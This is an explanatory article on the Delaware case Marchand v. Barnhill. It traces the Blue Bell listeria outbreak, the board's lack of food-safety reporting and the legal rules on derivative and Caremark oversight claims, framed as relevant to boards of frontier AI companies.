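# Marchand v. Barnhill: the Blue Bell listeria outbreak, "mission critical" risks and what they mean for frontier AI companies

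## How shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee a company

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously allowed a shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, to proceed with a suit against the company's directors after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three customers. The complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the opinion, called food safety "essential and mission critical" at a company with a single product. Companies that depend on building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, look similar in that respect, so the case comes up in discussions of what their boards must do about safety.

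The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties to it. Blue Bell had its plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama but is incorporated in Delaware, as are many of the largest American companies. Shareholder suits over failed oversight begin in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

### The company owns the claim

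A Delaware corporation's board runs its business or directs the people who do, which includes deciding whether the company should sue somebody. *In Search of the Caremark Junction* (Zharov, 2023) traces the derivative suit to a problem with this arrangement, which is that the directors who decide whether the company sues are sometimes the ones who harmed it. A derivative suit lets a shareholder bring the company's claim on its behalf.

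The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so if the suit succeeds, the money goes to the company, and the shareholder gains only to the extent that the shares are worth more. Zharov quotes a 2020 oversight ruling in which Vice Chancellor Glasscock, a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote that any recovery goes to "the corporation, not that corporation's victims". Customers who fell ill from Blue Bell's ice cream would have to sue for themselves, under other law. *Marchand* concerned the company's own loss from a shutdown that left it so short of cash that it had to take new investment on poor terms.

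Since the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must first ask the board to bring it, which lawyers call making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. This requirement is meant to let the company deal with the wrong itself and to screen out suits filed only to extract a settlement. Under the Court of Chancery's Rule 23.1, the complaint must give the reasons for skipping the demand "with particularity", so a general assertion that the directors are friends is not enough. Shareholders in oversight cases usually skip the demand and plead futility.

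Demand is futile if at least half the board could not decide impartially about the lawsuit, according to *Chancery Dismisses Fiduciary Duty Action Alleging Brophy and Caremark Claims*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a May 2025 ruling. Close ties to the person the company would sue can disqualify a director. The Blue Bell plaintiff also wanted to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and a vice president, which required casting doubt on the impartiality of directors who held eight of the board's 15 votes. The Court of Chancery found reason to doubt only seven. The Supreme Court added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981, and the Kruse family had led a fundraising campaign that resulted in a college building being named after him. Rankin had once voted against Kruse on a governance question, but Strine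 thought that suing someone was a much bigger step than voting against him.

A director is also unfit to decide on a demand if she faces a "substantial likelihood" of liability herself. Oversight suits depend mostly on this ground, so a judge deciding whether demand was futile has to ask whether the complaint makes out a good case against at least half the board. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026) dismissed the oversight suit against Boeing's directors, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown any liability that would keep the directors from considering a demand impartially.

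A March 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporation statute helps directors of listed companies. The Court of Chancery now applies a heightened presumption of independence to a director whom the board has found independent under stock-exchange rules, and it used that presumption to dismiss a suit over pay in June 2026 (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*). The presumption applies only if the director is not a party to the challenged transaction (Ra, 2026, *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144*). Oversight suits usually challenge directors' own inaction rather than a deal, so it is unclear how much the presumption will help directors in those suits.

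### Finding the facts before discovery

The court decides futility at the pleading stage, when it asks only whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would support a claim. The judge has to draw every reasonable inference in the shareholder's favor, but the facts must be specific. The shareholder also has to find them without discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit can make each other hand over documents and answer questions.

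Delaware strictly bars plaintiffs from using discovery to plead demand futility. In June 2025, at an earlier point in the Boeing case, the Delaware plaintiffs asked for the millions of pages that plaintiffs in a parallel federal suit had already received in discovery, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*. Zurn refused, even though nobody would have had to search for anything. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* points out that this left requests for company records as the main source of facts.

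Shareholders make books-and-records requests under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. They need a proper purpose, and investigating possible mismanagement qualifies if they have a "credible basis" for suspecting it. In March 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court held that sufficiently reliable hearsay can help supply that basis. *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (A&O Shearman, 2026) summarizes the case, which began with news reports about Paramount's controlling shareholder. The Blue Bell plaintiff made a section 220 request before suing, and the minutes he received barely mentioned food safety.

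For years the courts kept widening what a shareholder could get, from formal board papers to emails and text messages, as Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) recounts. The legislature reversed this on March 25, 2025. The Delaware Code now defines "books and records" by a closed list:

- the company's charter and bylaws
- minutes of shareholder meetings, general communications to shareholders and annual financial statements, each going back three years
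- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of what the board and its committees did
- materials that the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken"
- certain agreements with shareholders
- the questionnaires on which directors and officers report their independence

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) notes that the list of documents a shareholder can inspect does not include informal email. The shareholder must also describe the purpose of the request and the documents "with reasonable particularity", and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose.

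A shareholder can get records outside the list in two ways. If a company has no minutes or annual financial statements, or an exchange-listed company has no independence questionnaires, the court can order it to produce whatever served the same function. For any other record, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific document is "necessary and essential", which is hard to do without having seen it.

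Cooley raised the possibility that courts would apply the "compelling need" exception so often that the rule would have little effect. Two early rulings, both issued in December 2025 by magistrates (junior judicial officers of the court), do not settle the matter. One, in a dispute over the value of shares, borrowed the test that courts apply when a party wants to see the other side's protected legal work (*Chancery Interprets New Section 220*, 2026), which suggests a strict reading. In the other, *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Magistrate Wright (2025) gave the former chief executive of an events platform nearly everything he wanted. But the company had defaulted, so Wright took the complaint's facts as true, and a company that appears with lawyers will resist more strongly.

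No court has yet struck down the 2025 amendments to section 220 on constitutional grounds. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the 2025 law in February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026), but the challengers in that case had not contested the section 220 amendments.

The amendments may discourage oversight suits, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (2025). They probably do less harm to claims that the board never heard about a risk than to claims that directors ignored a warning. For the first kind, shareholders can still get the board's minutes, with no three-year limit, and minutes that don't mention the risk are the best evidence. For the second, the warning may have come in an email that never reached the formal board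 papers. A company might also argue that the phrase "in connection with actions taken" puts a briefing on which the directors took no action outside the list.

A company can also hand over documents on the condition that everything in them counts as part of any complaint the shareholder later files on the subject. The judge can then read the reassuring pages as well as the damaging ones. In the Boeing case, Zurn checked the plaintiffs' quotations against the board papers, which described efforts to fix many of the problems the plaintiffs had listed.

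### Why carelessness is not enough

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide, and only gross negligence breaches it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the good-faith belief that what they do serves the company. A director typically breaches it by enriching herself at the company's expense. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) held for the Delaware Supreme Court that a director who acts in bad faith is also disloyal, even if she has no conflict of interest and gains nothing.

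Whether directors must pay damages can depend on which duty they broke. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's charter may excuse its directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, which lawyers call exculpation. Similar statutes became common across the United States after Delaware passed its own, and Delaware extended the option to officers in August 2022, according to *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023). The charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. It also cannot protect officers in a derivative suit, so a chief executive can still owe the company damages for gross negligence where an outside director would owe none.

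If a board has been grossly negligent about safety but the charter contains an exculpation clause, the directors would owe no damages. Because they face no substantial likelihood of liability, they can judge impartially whether the company should sue, unless some other tie compromises their judgment. Without such a tie, demand is not futile, and the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the board did its job well. To avoid dismissal, a shareholder needs facts that suggest bad faith.

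Bad faith depends on what the directors knew and intended. Holland took three examples of it from an earlier case about Disney: acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty. Oversight suits are nearly always about the third. To be liable, directors must have known that they were not doing their job. They seldom write that down, so a court has to infer it from what the board did and failed to do. This is why so much of the case law is about committees, agendas and minutes.

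### The rule and its two kinds of claim

The oversight claim is also called a *Caremark* claim, after the 1996 case in which Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement of a suit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company under investigation over payments for patient referrals. The Delaware Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors need not look for wrongdoing until something makes them suspicious. Allen read that decision narrowly and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for getting information to them. Ten years later the Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter*.

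Under Holland's version of the rule, a shareholder can make the claim in two ways. In a no-system claim, the shareholder alleges that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". The standard example is Blue Bell, whose board apparently had no committee or regular process for food safety. In an ignored-warnings claim, the shareholder alleges that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or to act on red flags, which are warnings that reach the directors and show clearly enough that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. An example is the suit over Regions Bank. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the bank's board may have kept possibly illegal practices going for a year and a half because it worried about profits. In both kinds of claim, the shareholder must show that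 the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and judges have repeated the phrase ever since. Most of what happens in a large company never comes before the directors, so plaintiffs are asking them to pay for things that employees did out of their sight. Directors who set up a monitoring system can still defeat the claim if it worked badly, and the size of the disaster proves little by itself. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but the directors won because they had set up a compliance program and received regular reports on it. Holland wrote that the plaintiffs were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

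Claims that directors ignored warnings are also difficult because boards hear about problems all the time. In the 2026 Boeing case, the plaintiffs devoted 95 pages to supposed red flags and still lost, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Each warning had to reach the directors, point clearly to illegality or coming disaster, and be closely connected to the harm that followed, and the directors had to have consciously ignored it.

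Oversight claims are hard to win partly by design. Allen thought that a demanding test probably served shareholders, because it makes qualified people more willing to sit on boards while still giving them a reason to take the work seriously. That reason may be weak, though, if directors are almost never held liable. Zharov notes that almost all oversight claims have failed at the pleading stage, and the few that survive it still have to be proved. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision allowed the Blue Bell shareholder to proceed to discovery and try to prove his case.

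## The Blue Bell listeria outbreak, 2009 to 2015

Blue Bell started in 1907 as a creamery in Brenham, Texas. E.F. Kruse took over the struggling business in 1919, and his family was still running it nearly a century later. His grandson Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and chairman in 2014. Paul's cousin Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, oversaw the plants in Brenham; Broken Arrow, Oklahoma; and Sylacauga, Alabama. In 2014 Blue Bell sold ice cream in 23 states and took in more than $700 million a year, according to Vice Chancellor Slights of the Court of Chancery, who dismissed the shareholder's suit in 2018. The Delaware Supreme Court later revived the suit.

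Kruse and Bridges were directors as well as managers, so the allegation that the board never heard about listeria is about the other directors. One of them, Richard Dickson, had apparently once managed the Broken Arrow plant.

Much of the story before 2015 comes from the shareholder's complaint, which both courts had to accept as true at the pleading stage. The test results have firmer support because investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recorded them in 2015, though their forms carry a notice that the observations are not the agency's final determination. The counts of the sick and dead come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The board minutes are company documents that both courts quoted, but it is only an inference that the directors heard nothing about listeria outside the meetings.

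### Why listeria is dangerous in an ice-cream plant

*Listeria monocytogenes* lives in soil, water and cow's milk, and it can grow at temperatures around freezing, as *Novel Approaches to Environmental Monitoring and Control of Listeria monocytogenes* explains. Some people it infects have only a mild, flu-like illness, but in others the bacteria spread from the gut to the blood or brain. An infected pregnant woman can lose her baby, and the elderly and people with weak immune systems are also at high risk. Listeria kills about 260 people a year in the United States.

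Ice-cream makers pasteurize their mix, heating it enough to kill bacteria like listeria. Blue Bell's products picked up listeria from the plants after that step, according to *Listeria monocytogenes Growth Kinetics in Milkshakes*. This is why inspectors care so much about drips and dirty equipment. Water that condenses on a pipe or ceiling can carry bacteria into an open tank of pasteurized mix, and nobody heats the ice cream again before eating it. Freezing stops listeria from multiplying but does not kill it. Blue Bell's products could keep for up to two years, as the CDC warned in *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Blue Bell Creameries Products*, so a contaminated carton could make someone ill long after it left the factory.

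### What managers knew and what the minutes show

In July 2009, FDA inspectors at the Brenham plant saw condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons and onto sandwich wafers. They returned in May 2010 and found another drip, torn ingredient containers, and a spider in its web near the ingredients. Alabama's inspectors noted standing water and dripping pipes at Sylacauga in 2011 and ordered cleaning and repairs there in 2012 and 2013. The FDA criticized how workers at Broken Arrow handled equipment and containers in March 2012.

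Strine took this list from the complaint, which left out facts favorable to Blue Bell. Slights also reviewed the inspection reports and found that Blue Bell had put steel shrouds around the sandwich fillers on the day of the 2009 report, and that the FDA had verified the repair. Two reports on Brenham in 2012 raised no significant objections. The FDA had classified its May 2010 visit as "no action indicated", according to its *Establishment Inspection Report* (2012). Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Reports Show Blue Bell Food Safety Violations Dating Back 8 Years* (2015) notes that a set of inspection reports from 2007 to 2012 showed many problems but no listeria. A director who had read every report would have learned that hygiene was uneven, but not that anyone had found listeria.

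The company's own tests at Broken Arrow were more worrying. The FDA (2015) counted five positive listeria samples in 2013, ten in 2014, and one each in January and February 2015. They came from parts of the plant and its equipment that did not touch food. The tests detected listeria as a genus, which includes harmless species, and Blue Bell did not find out which species it had. But a place where one kind of listeria survives can also harbor the dangerous one. In both January and April 2014, a spot that had tested positive did so again after workers cleaned it. Blue Bell told investigators that it responded to positive results by doing its usual cleaning more thoroughly. It did not look for the cause, and its listeria testing did not cover surfaces that touched food.

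Blue Bell also tested its mix and finished products for coliforms, bacteria that are a rough sign of poor sanitation. Oklahoma allowed up to 20 colony-forming units per milliliter in frozen desserts. Six samples exceeded that level in April 2014 (the complaint counted three), and 23 did in February 2015, including one at 840. As Slights pointed out, the complaint did not connect the coliforms to the listeria, so they are evidence of dirty conditions but not of the outbreak's source.

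The table lists these events alongside the board minutes. The shareholder obtained minutes only from January 2014 onward, so they cannot show what directors heard before then.

| Date | What management learned | What the board minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | Inspectors find hygiene problems at all three plants | No minutes obtained |
| 2013 | Five positive listeria tests at Broken Arrow | No minutes obtained |
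| January 2014 | Two positive tests in a row from the same spot at Broken Arrow | January 29: no mention of listeria |
| April 2014 | Two more positives in a row from one spot; six high coliform results | April 29: plant operations "discussed briefly"; "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator |
| June–July 2014 | Alabama inspectors again find problems at Sylacauga | June 26: production, training grants, an oven overhaul |
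| September 2014 | | September 30: an outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| October 2014 | | October 29: the company "scored well" on outside audits |
| 2014 as a whole | Ten positive listeria tests at Broken Arrow | No mention of listeria |
| February 13, 2015 | Texas reports listeria in Blue Bell products | |
| February 19, 2015 | Swab taken from a drain at Brenham, later positive | February 19: no mention of listeria |
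| February 23–25, 2015 | Blue Bell starts pulling products | February 25: first mention of a recall |

The good report in April came from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which is not a food-safety agency. According to Strine, the September remark about the audit was the only board-level discussion of food safety before the recall. Slights found a similar remark in the October minutes, but the minutes did not identify the auditors or describe their findings. The directors heard good news about sanitation in a year when the company's laboratory kept reporting listeria.

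Blue Bell monitored food safety inside its plants with a sanitation manual, written procedures for customer complaints, and an outside laboratory. Judging by the board's minutes, management apparently did not pass bad results on to the board. This became the basis of the claim that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

### From the first state test to the total recall

In early February 2015, South Carolina's health department found *Listeria monocytogenes* in a routine sample of Blue Bell products and alerted Texas. Texas officials tested products from Brenham, found the bacterium in two of them, and told the company on February 13.

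Blue Bell had stopped one of its Brenham production lines on January 30 for routine cleaning. Before restarting it, workers swabbed the equipment, and samples taken from a freezer drain on February 19 and 21 tested positive, according to the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015) for the plant. The board met on February 19, after the annual shareholders' meeting. Management had known about the state's results for six days, but the minutes contain nothing about listeria, contamination or a recall.

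The company restarted the line on February 23. At about the same time it began what Strine called a "limited recall", though accounts of this step differ. *Appellees' Answering Brief* (Dudderar, Dunkelberger and colleagues, 2019), written by the directors' lawyers, dates the first recall to early March. According to *Texas Creamery Blue Bell to Plead Guilty, Pay $19M over Listeria Outbreak* (Insurance Journal, 2020), a report on the later criminal case, Blue Bell took steps in February to remove the two products from stores but did not recall them. If that is right, the directors' first news of the problem was misleading, because the minutes of February 25 refer to a "recent recall of products". The same minutes record that the FDA was working with Texas inspectors and that more information should follow within days or weeks. Strine attributed this report to Bridges, but Slights attributed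 it to Kruse.

The board did not schedule emergency meetings and, as Strine put it, left the response to management. In early March, health authorities began to suspect that Blue Bell's ice cream had infected people in Kansas. On March 9, the company again found listeria on the restarted line, this time on a surface that touched food. It never offered that day's batch for sale.

Kansas officials then found the bacterium in a small cup of chocolate ice cream that the Broken Arrow plant had made on April 15, 2014. Blue Bell had been distributing cups from that lot for eleven months. On March 23, 2015, it recalled all its ice cream in that type of cup, which it sold to institutions. The board met two days later and passed a resolution supporting Kruse, management and the employees, and encouraging them to make sure everything the company sold was wholesome.

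Blue Bell extended the recall on April 7. The directors learned on April 10 that the Justice Department might investigate. On April 20 the company recalled all its products on the market, and at about the same time stopped production at all its plants.

### How investigators linked the illnesses to the ice cream

Investigators compared bacteria from patients with bacteria from Blue Bell's products and plants. One method, pulsed-field gel electrophoresis, cuts up a bacterium's DNA and sorts the pieces by size, producing a fingerprint-like pattern. Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of the DNA and can distinguish strains that look alike under the older method. Laboratories across the country store patients' results in a database called PulseNet, so investigators could search for people who had fallen ill years earlier, when no one suspected ice cream as the source.

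The search found five patients in three states who had fallen ill between 2010 and 2014, according to *Whole Genome Sequencing*. The CDC's final count, which included the Kansas patients, was ten people: five in Kansas, three in Texas, and one each in Arizona and Oklahoma. All ten were hospitalized and three, all in Kansas, died, according to Food Safety News' *CDC Says Its Investigation Into Listeria Outbreak is Over* (2015). The first of the ten patients fell ill in January 2010, six months after the first inspection in the complaint.

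Strine's opinion mentions eight patients, five in Kansas and three in Texas. This was the CDC's count on April 8, 2015, according to its 2015 case charts. By April 21 the count had risen to ten, the number Slights used. Strine and Slights give the same number of deaths.

All five Kansas patients caught listeria while in the same hospital for other illnesses. The hospital used Blue Bell scoops in its milkshakes. Pouillot, Klontz and colleagues (2016), in *Infectious Dose of Listeria monocytogenes in Outbreak Linked to Ice Cream*, found that strains from four of the patients matched the scoops. The fifth patient's strain matched nothing investigators collected, so the genetic evidence ties nine of the ten patients to Blue Bell. The three matched patients whose food histories were known had each drunk two or three of the milkshakes.

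FDA scientists tested 2,320 scoops made between November 2014 and March 2015 and found listeria in 99.4% of them, according to *Recovery and Growth Potential of Listeria monocytogenes in Temperature Abused Milkshakes*. The levels were low, averaging about eight cells per gram. In their low-exposure scenario, Pouillot and colleagues estimated one serious infection per 38,000 or so servings in the general population and one per 181 servings among highly susceptible people. In their high-exposure scenario, they estimated about one per 339,000 and one per 816.

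The line that made the scoops had been producing contaminated ice cream for at least a year. The contamination could last that long partly because most people who ate the ice cream did not become seriously ill, which made customer complaints a poor way to detect it. The company needed to test for it and act on the results.

The directors' lawyers argued that the shareholder had never explained how the positive tests of 2013 and 2014 were connected to the contamination of 2015. This was a reasonable objection for the Kansas patients, because the complaint connects their infections to Brenham, while the earlier positive tests came from Broken Arrow. Pouillot and colleagues do not name the plants, but their study links the patients outside Kansas to a second Blue Bell plant. That must be Broken Arrow, the only other plant where investigators reported finding the dangerous species. The chocolate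 cup that tested positive in Kansas also came from there. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Blue Bell told federal inspectors it believed listeria had spread through a drainage system at an Oklahoma plant. Because the company did not identify the species in its early positives, it is hard to tell whether those positives came from the strains that made people ill.

### What the FDA found in the plants

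FDA investigators inspected all three plants between March and May 2015. At Brenham, on March 17 and 18, they watched condensation drip into pints of mint chocolate, half-gallons of Cookies 'n Cream, and molds that workers then filled with ice cream. Texas had reported listeria in products from that plant more than a month earlier.

The list for Broken Arrow was longer, with twelve observations. The investigators' swabs tested positive for *Listeria monocytogenes*, and so did a batch of banana pudding ice cream that had reached customers. The water for washing equipment was not as hot as the sanitizer's label required. A worker touched a machine, his hat and the ice cream with the same gloves. The investigators marked this as a repeat of a 2012 violation.

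Of Blue Bell's plants, Sylacauga had the best inspection results. The FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015) for that plant include no positive listeria test. But the plant's testing program, like Broken Arrow's, did not cover surfaces that touched food, and workers had duct-taped a space heater to the production equipment, directly under a tray of chocolate.

The complaint described these findings as old problems that nobody had fixed, while Dudderar and colleagues replied that almost none of them had appeared in earlier inspections. Both overstated their case. Condensation and careless handling had come up before, but Blue Bell had corrected some of the specific faults, and the courts' descriptions of earlier findings do not include the gaps in its testing. The complaint also repeated former employees' accounts from press interviews, which no court has tested. One former employee described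 orders to take ice cream that had dripped off a machine and pour it into mix for later use.

### The cash crisis and the Moo Partners investment

With its plants closed, Blue Bell had nothing to sell. It laid off 37% of its 3,900 workers and warned shareholders that it was close to collapse. The operating business stopped paying distributions to its partners. Jack Marchand owned stock in the largest partner, a holding company.

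Blue Bell needed about $125 million to stay in business. It approached JPMorgan Chase first. Rankin, the retired finance chief on the board, also told his brother-in-law, Bill Reimann, that the company was short of cash. Reimann was vice president of Moo Partners, a fund controlled by the Texas investor Sid Bass. The board turned down Moo's first offer in May 2015 and tried to raise money from existing investors instead. That failed, and on July 7 the directors accepted a revised offer from Moo.

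Moo provided a $125 million credit facility. In return it received a warrant to buy 42% of the company at a fixed price of $50,000 a share, or $100 million in all. It could also appoint a director with a third of the board's votes, and it chose Reimann. In February 2016 he persuaded the board to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, both of which Paul Kruse held. Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, and the board reversed its decision, with Reimann and Rankin voting against the reversal.

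The existing shareholders kept their shares, but each share would be a smaller part of the company if Moo used its warrant. The price was also low compared with Blue Bell's earlier dividends of $4,000 a share every quarter. Moo could buy in for little more than three years' worth of those dividends. Marchand's 29 shares had paid him $464,000 a year before the outbreak.

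## Marchand v. Barnhill: what the court required of a board

Jack Marchand sued in August 2017, using the minutes he had obtained from Blue Bell. He accused Paul Kruse and Greg Bridges, as officers, of knowingly disregarding the contamination. He also accused ten of the eleven directors of failing to set up any system to monitor food safety, leaving out only Reimann, who had joined after the outbreak. In September 2018 Slights dismissed both claims because Marchand had not shown that demand was futile.

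### The case for the directors

The test for a no-system claim in *Stone v. Ritter* uses the word "utterly." Slights looked it up in a dictionary ("absolute, total") and thought the Supreme Court had chosen it on purpose.

Blue Bell appeared to have food-safety controls. The FDA's inspection reports described hygiene training for new employees, quality-control staff who oversaw testing, swabs of the plant environment and practice recalls. Besides its manual, complaint procedures and outside laboratory, the company had an outside firm, Silliker, to audit its sanitation. Federal and state inspectors visited the plants, and Marchand did not allege that Blue Bell lacked any monitoring system that regulators required.

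The directors also received regular reports on operations from Kruse and from Bridges, who ran the plants and reported to Kruse. Marchand objected that the board had no committee for health and safety. He cited two cases in which judges had remarked that, after an accounting fraud, the lack of an audit committee might be evidence of failed oversight. Slights replied that no legal authority required a board to form a committee for every risk, particularly when the company was managing the risk in its plants and the directors heard about operations regularly.

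He concluded that Marchand was challenging the effectiveness of Blue Bell's controls, not their existence. This is a serious point, because a plaintiff can find a control that failed after almost any disaster.

Slights could not tell whether Marchand also meant to bring an ignored-warnings claim. If he did, the claim failed, because Marchand himself maintained that no warning had reached the board. Marchand also argued that the directors should have actively helped manage the crisis once they learned of the recall, but Slights saw no facts suggesting that they had acted in bad faith by leaving it to management.

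This did not mean that Blue Bell had handled listeria well. Less than three months earlier, in *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries*, Slights had let investors in the operating partnership sue its general partner over the same outbreak. The partnership agreement required the general partner to use its "best efforts" and follow sound industry practice. He considered that much closer to a negligence standard, whereas Marchand had to show bad faith. "Standards matter," Slights wrote in explaining why the two suits had different outcomes.

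The dismissal was weak because it protected a board that asked no questions. The claim that the board had no oversight system failed because the company had manuals and audits. The claim that the directors ignored warnings also failed, since they didn't know of any. On this reasoning, directors who never asked about listeria were safer from liability than directors who had asked and heard bad news.

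### A system for the board

All five justices of the Supreme Court heard the appeal, and on June 18, 2019 they reversed. Strine still agreed with the lower court that oversight claims are hard to win and that the plaintiff must show bad faith. He also wrote that the court was not judging after the fact how well a reporting system had worked.

Slights had accepted controls anywhere in the company, while Strine required a system that informed the board. *Stone v. Ritter* refers only to "any reporting or information system or controls", so Slights had some support in the wording. But Strine went back to Allen's explanation in *Caremark* that directors need to be satisfied that the right information will reach them in good time, as part of ordinary operations. A sanitation manual, for example, explains how to clean a machine but doesn't inform directors that the machine is still dirty.

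According to Strine, directors have to "try", in good faith, to set up a reasonable system that keeps the board itself informed. He wrote that a board must "make a good faith effort to exercise its duty of care", so directors who do not try at all have acted in bad faith and been disloyal, while those who try and do it badly have been careless at worst.

Directors who try to set up an oversight system have a lot of freedom to fit it to their industry and the company's resources, and how much detail they receive is a matter of business judgment. Strine quoted Allen's remark that the duty cannot require directors to know everything about a company's operations, because no large company could work that way.

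The structure of the Blue Bell group made no difference. Marchand's shares were in a holding company with no plants of its own, and Slights had asked both sides for extra briefing on what the directors of such a company must oversee. He never ruled on the question. In a footnote, Strine approved of treating the whole group as one enterprise when judging the complaint.

### The six facts

Strine listed six facts that Marchand had fairly alleged about the period before the outbreak, using the company's records:

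- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required management to keep the board informed about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule for considering food-safety risks, such as every quarter or twice a year.
- Management received reports containing "red, or at least yellow, flags" in an important period before the deaths, and the minutes contain no evidence that it disclosed them to the board.
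- Management gave the board some good news about food safety but withheld important reports that presented a very different picture.
- Nothing in the minutes suggests that the board discussed food safety regularly.

These facts overlap, and Strine did not say which of them a plaintiff could leave out. He did not hold that every food company needs a food-safety committee. A regular slot at full board meetings, or a rule about what management had to report, would have served the same purpose.

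The judges drew opposite conclusions from Bridges's remark that Silliker's audit "went well". Slights counted it among the regular reports that showed a system at work. Strine saw it as management choosing what the directors heard, and found that nothing required management to report bad news as well as good.

The directors' lawyers supplied some of the minutes. At a hearing in March 2018, Slights asked whether Blue Bell had a board-level reporting system, and the lawyers offered to send more minutes. They submitted those from April 2014 to February 2015, as Dudderar and colleagues recount. Strine quoted the April and September minutes from that batch to show that there had been no board-level reporting.

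Gaps in the minutes don't prove that the directors never discussed food safety. Minutes are summaries, and the directors may have talked about it over lunch or on a visit to a plant. In June 2014 they were planning a tour of the new palletizing and cold-storage area. These gaps were enough at the pleading stage, but at a trial the directors could have testified about any such conversations.

Silence also does not by itself establish bad faith. No document quoted in either opinion shows a Blue Bell director thinking about food safety and deciding not to ask. Strine inferred conscious failure from the lack of any effort on a subject so obviously important to the company. That seems fair for a complaint, since any director of an ice-cream company must have known that the ice cream had to be safe. But a director might have known that and still honestly believed that Kruse and Bridges were handling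 it. Marchand would have had to disprove that at trial.

The connection between the board's failure and the harm was also loose. Strine wrote that regular reports to the board "might" have led the company to fix the deficiencies the FDA found in 2015, and he did not need to go further at that stage.

### Why FDA rules and operations reports were not enough

On appeal, the directors' lawyers, Dudderar and colleagues, defended the dismissal with the same argument that had won it. They argued that a court should ask only whether "any" systems or controls existed, not whether they were adequate. They described Blue Bell's compliance program as comprehensive and pointed to the same controls that had persuaded Slights. In answering the claim that the board had no system, they did not name a committee, schedule or reporting rule of the board's own.

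Strine accepted that Blue Bell had "nominally complied" with FDA regulations, but he thought this was irrelevant. The regulations he cited require a food manufacturer to write a food-safety plan, analyze the hazards, and set up and monitor controls. Managers do this work, and the requirements are "not typically directed at the board", so meeting them showed only that management was following some of the law.

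Inspections did not keep the board informed either, because the results went to management. According to a March 2011 inspection report that Slights cited, Blue Bell had named Kruse and Bridges as the officers responsible for FDA matters at its plants. Both were also directors, but Strine did not treat their knowledge of the inspections as the board's. This makes sense if the purpose of a board is to supervise the executives, since directors cannot supervise a chief executive on a subject if only he knows the facts.

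The directors' other defense was that management regularly reported to them on "operational issues". Strine called this response "telling", pointing out that management will mention some operational issue at every board meeting of every company. If that were enough, the oversight duty would be "a chimera", since no board that met could breach it.

### Boards that had tried

Some precedents favored the directors, including cases with terrible facts. Strine explained that plaintiffs in those cases usually lost because they had to concede that the board had some monitoring system of its own, such as a committee for the relevant risk, a protocol requiring regular reports to the board, or outside monitors, auditors or consultants.

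In *Stone v. Ritter*, an outside auditor's report showed that the bank's board had approved policies on reporting suspicious transactions and had made particular employees and departments responsible for filing the reports. The board then relied on periodic updates from them. This system failed, but the directors had set it up and put considerable resources into it.

The suit against the directors of General Motors, which the Court of Chancery dismissed in 2015, is the closest comparison because customers had died there too. The plaintiffs accepted that GM had a system for reporting risks to the board but argued that it should have had a better one. Slights and the Blue Bell directors' lawyers both relied on this case, and they would probably have been right to if Blue Bell's board had received even mediocre reports on food safety. But Marchand had alleged that the board had no reporting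 system.

In *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017), shareholders sued Duke Energy's directors over the ponds where the company stored coal ash. Management had given the board presentations on problems with the ponds and what the company was doing to address regulators' concerns. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal. Directors who know about a problem can therefore rely on management's account of the remedy and still defeat a lawsuit.

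Strine also cited *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), in which managers had backdated stock options, pretending that the company had granted them on an earlier date, and had deliberately hidden this from the board's audit committee. That suit failed. Marchand's survived, although he too alleged that managers had kept bad news from the board. The board in *Desimone* had at least given a committee a job to do, whereas Blue Bell's board had given nobody the job of asking about food safety, so its managers did not have to deceive anyone.

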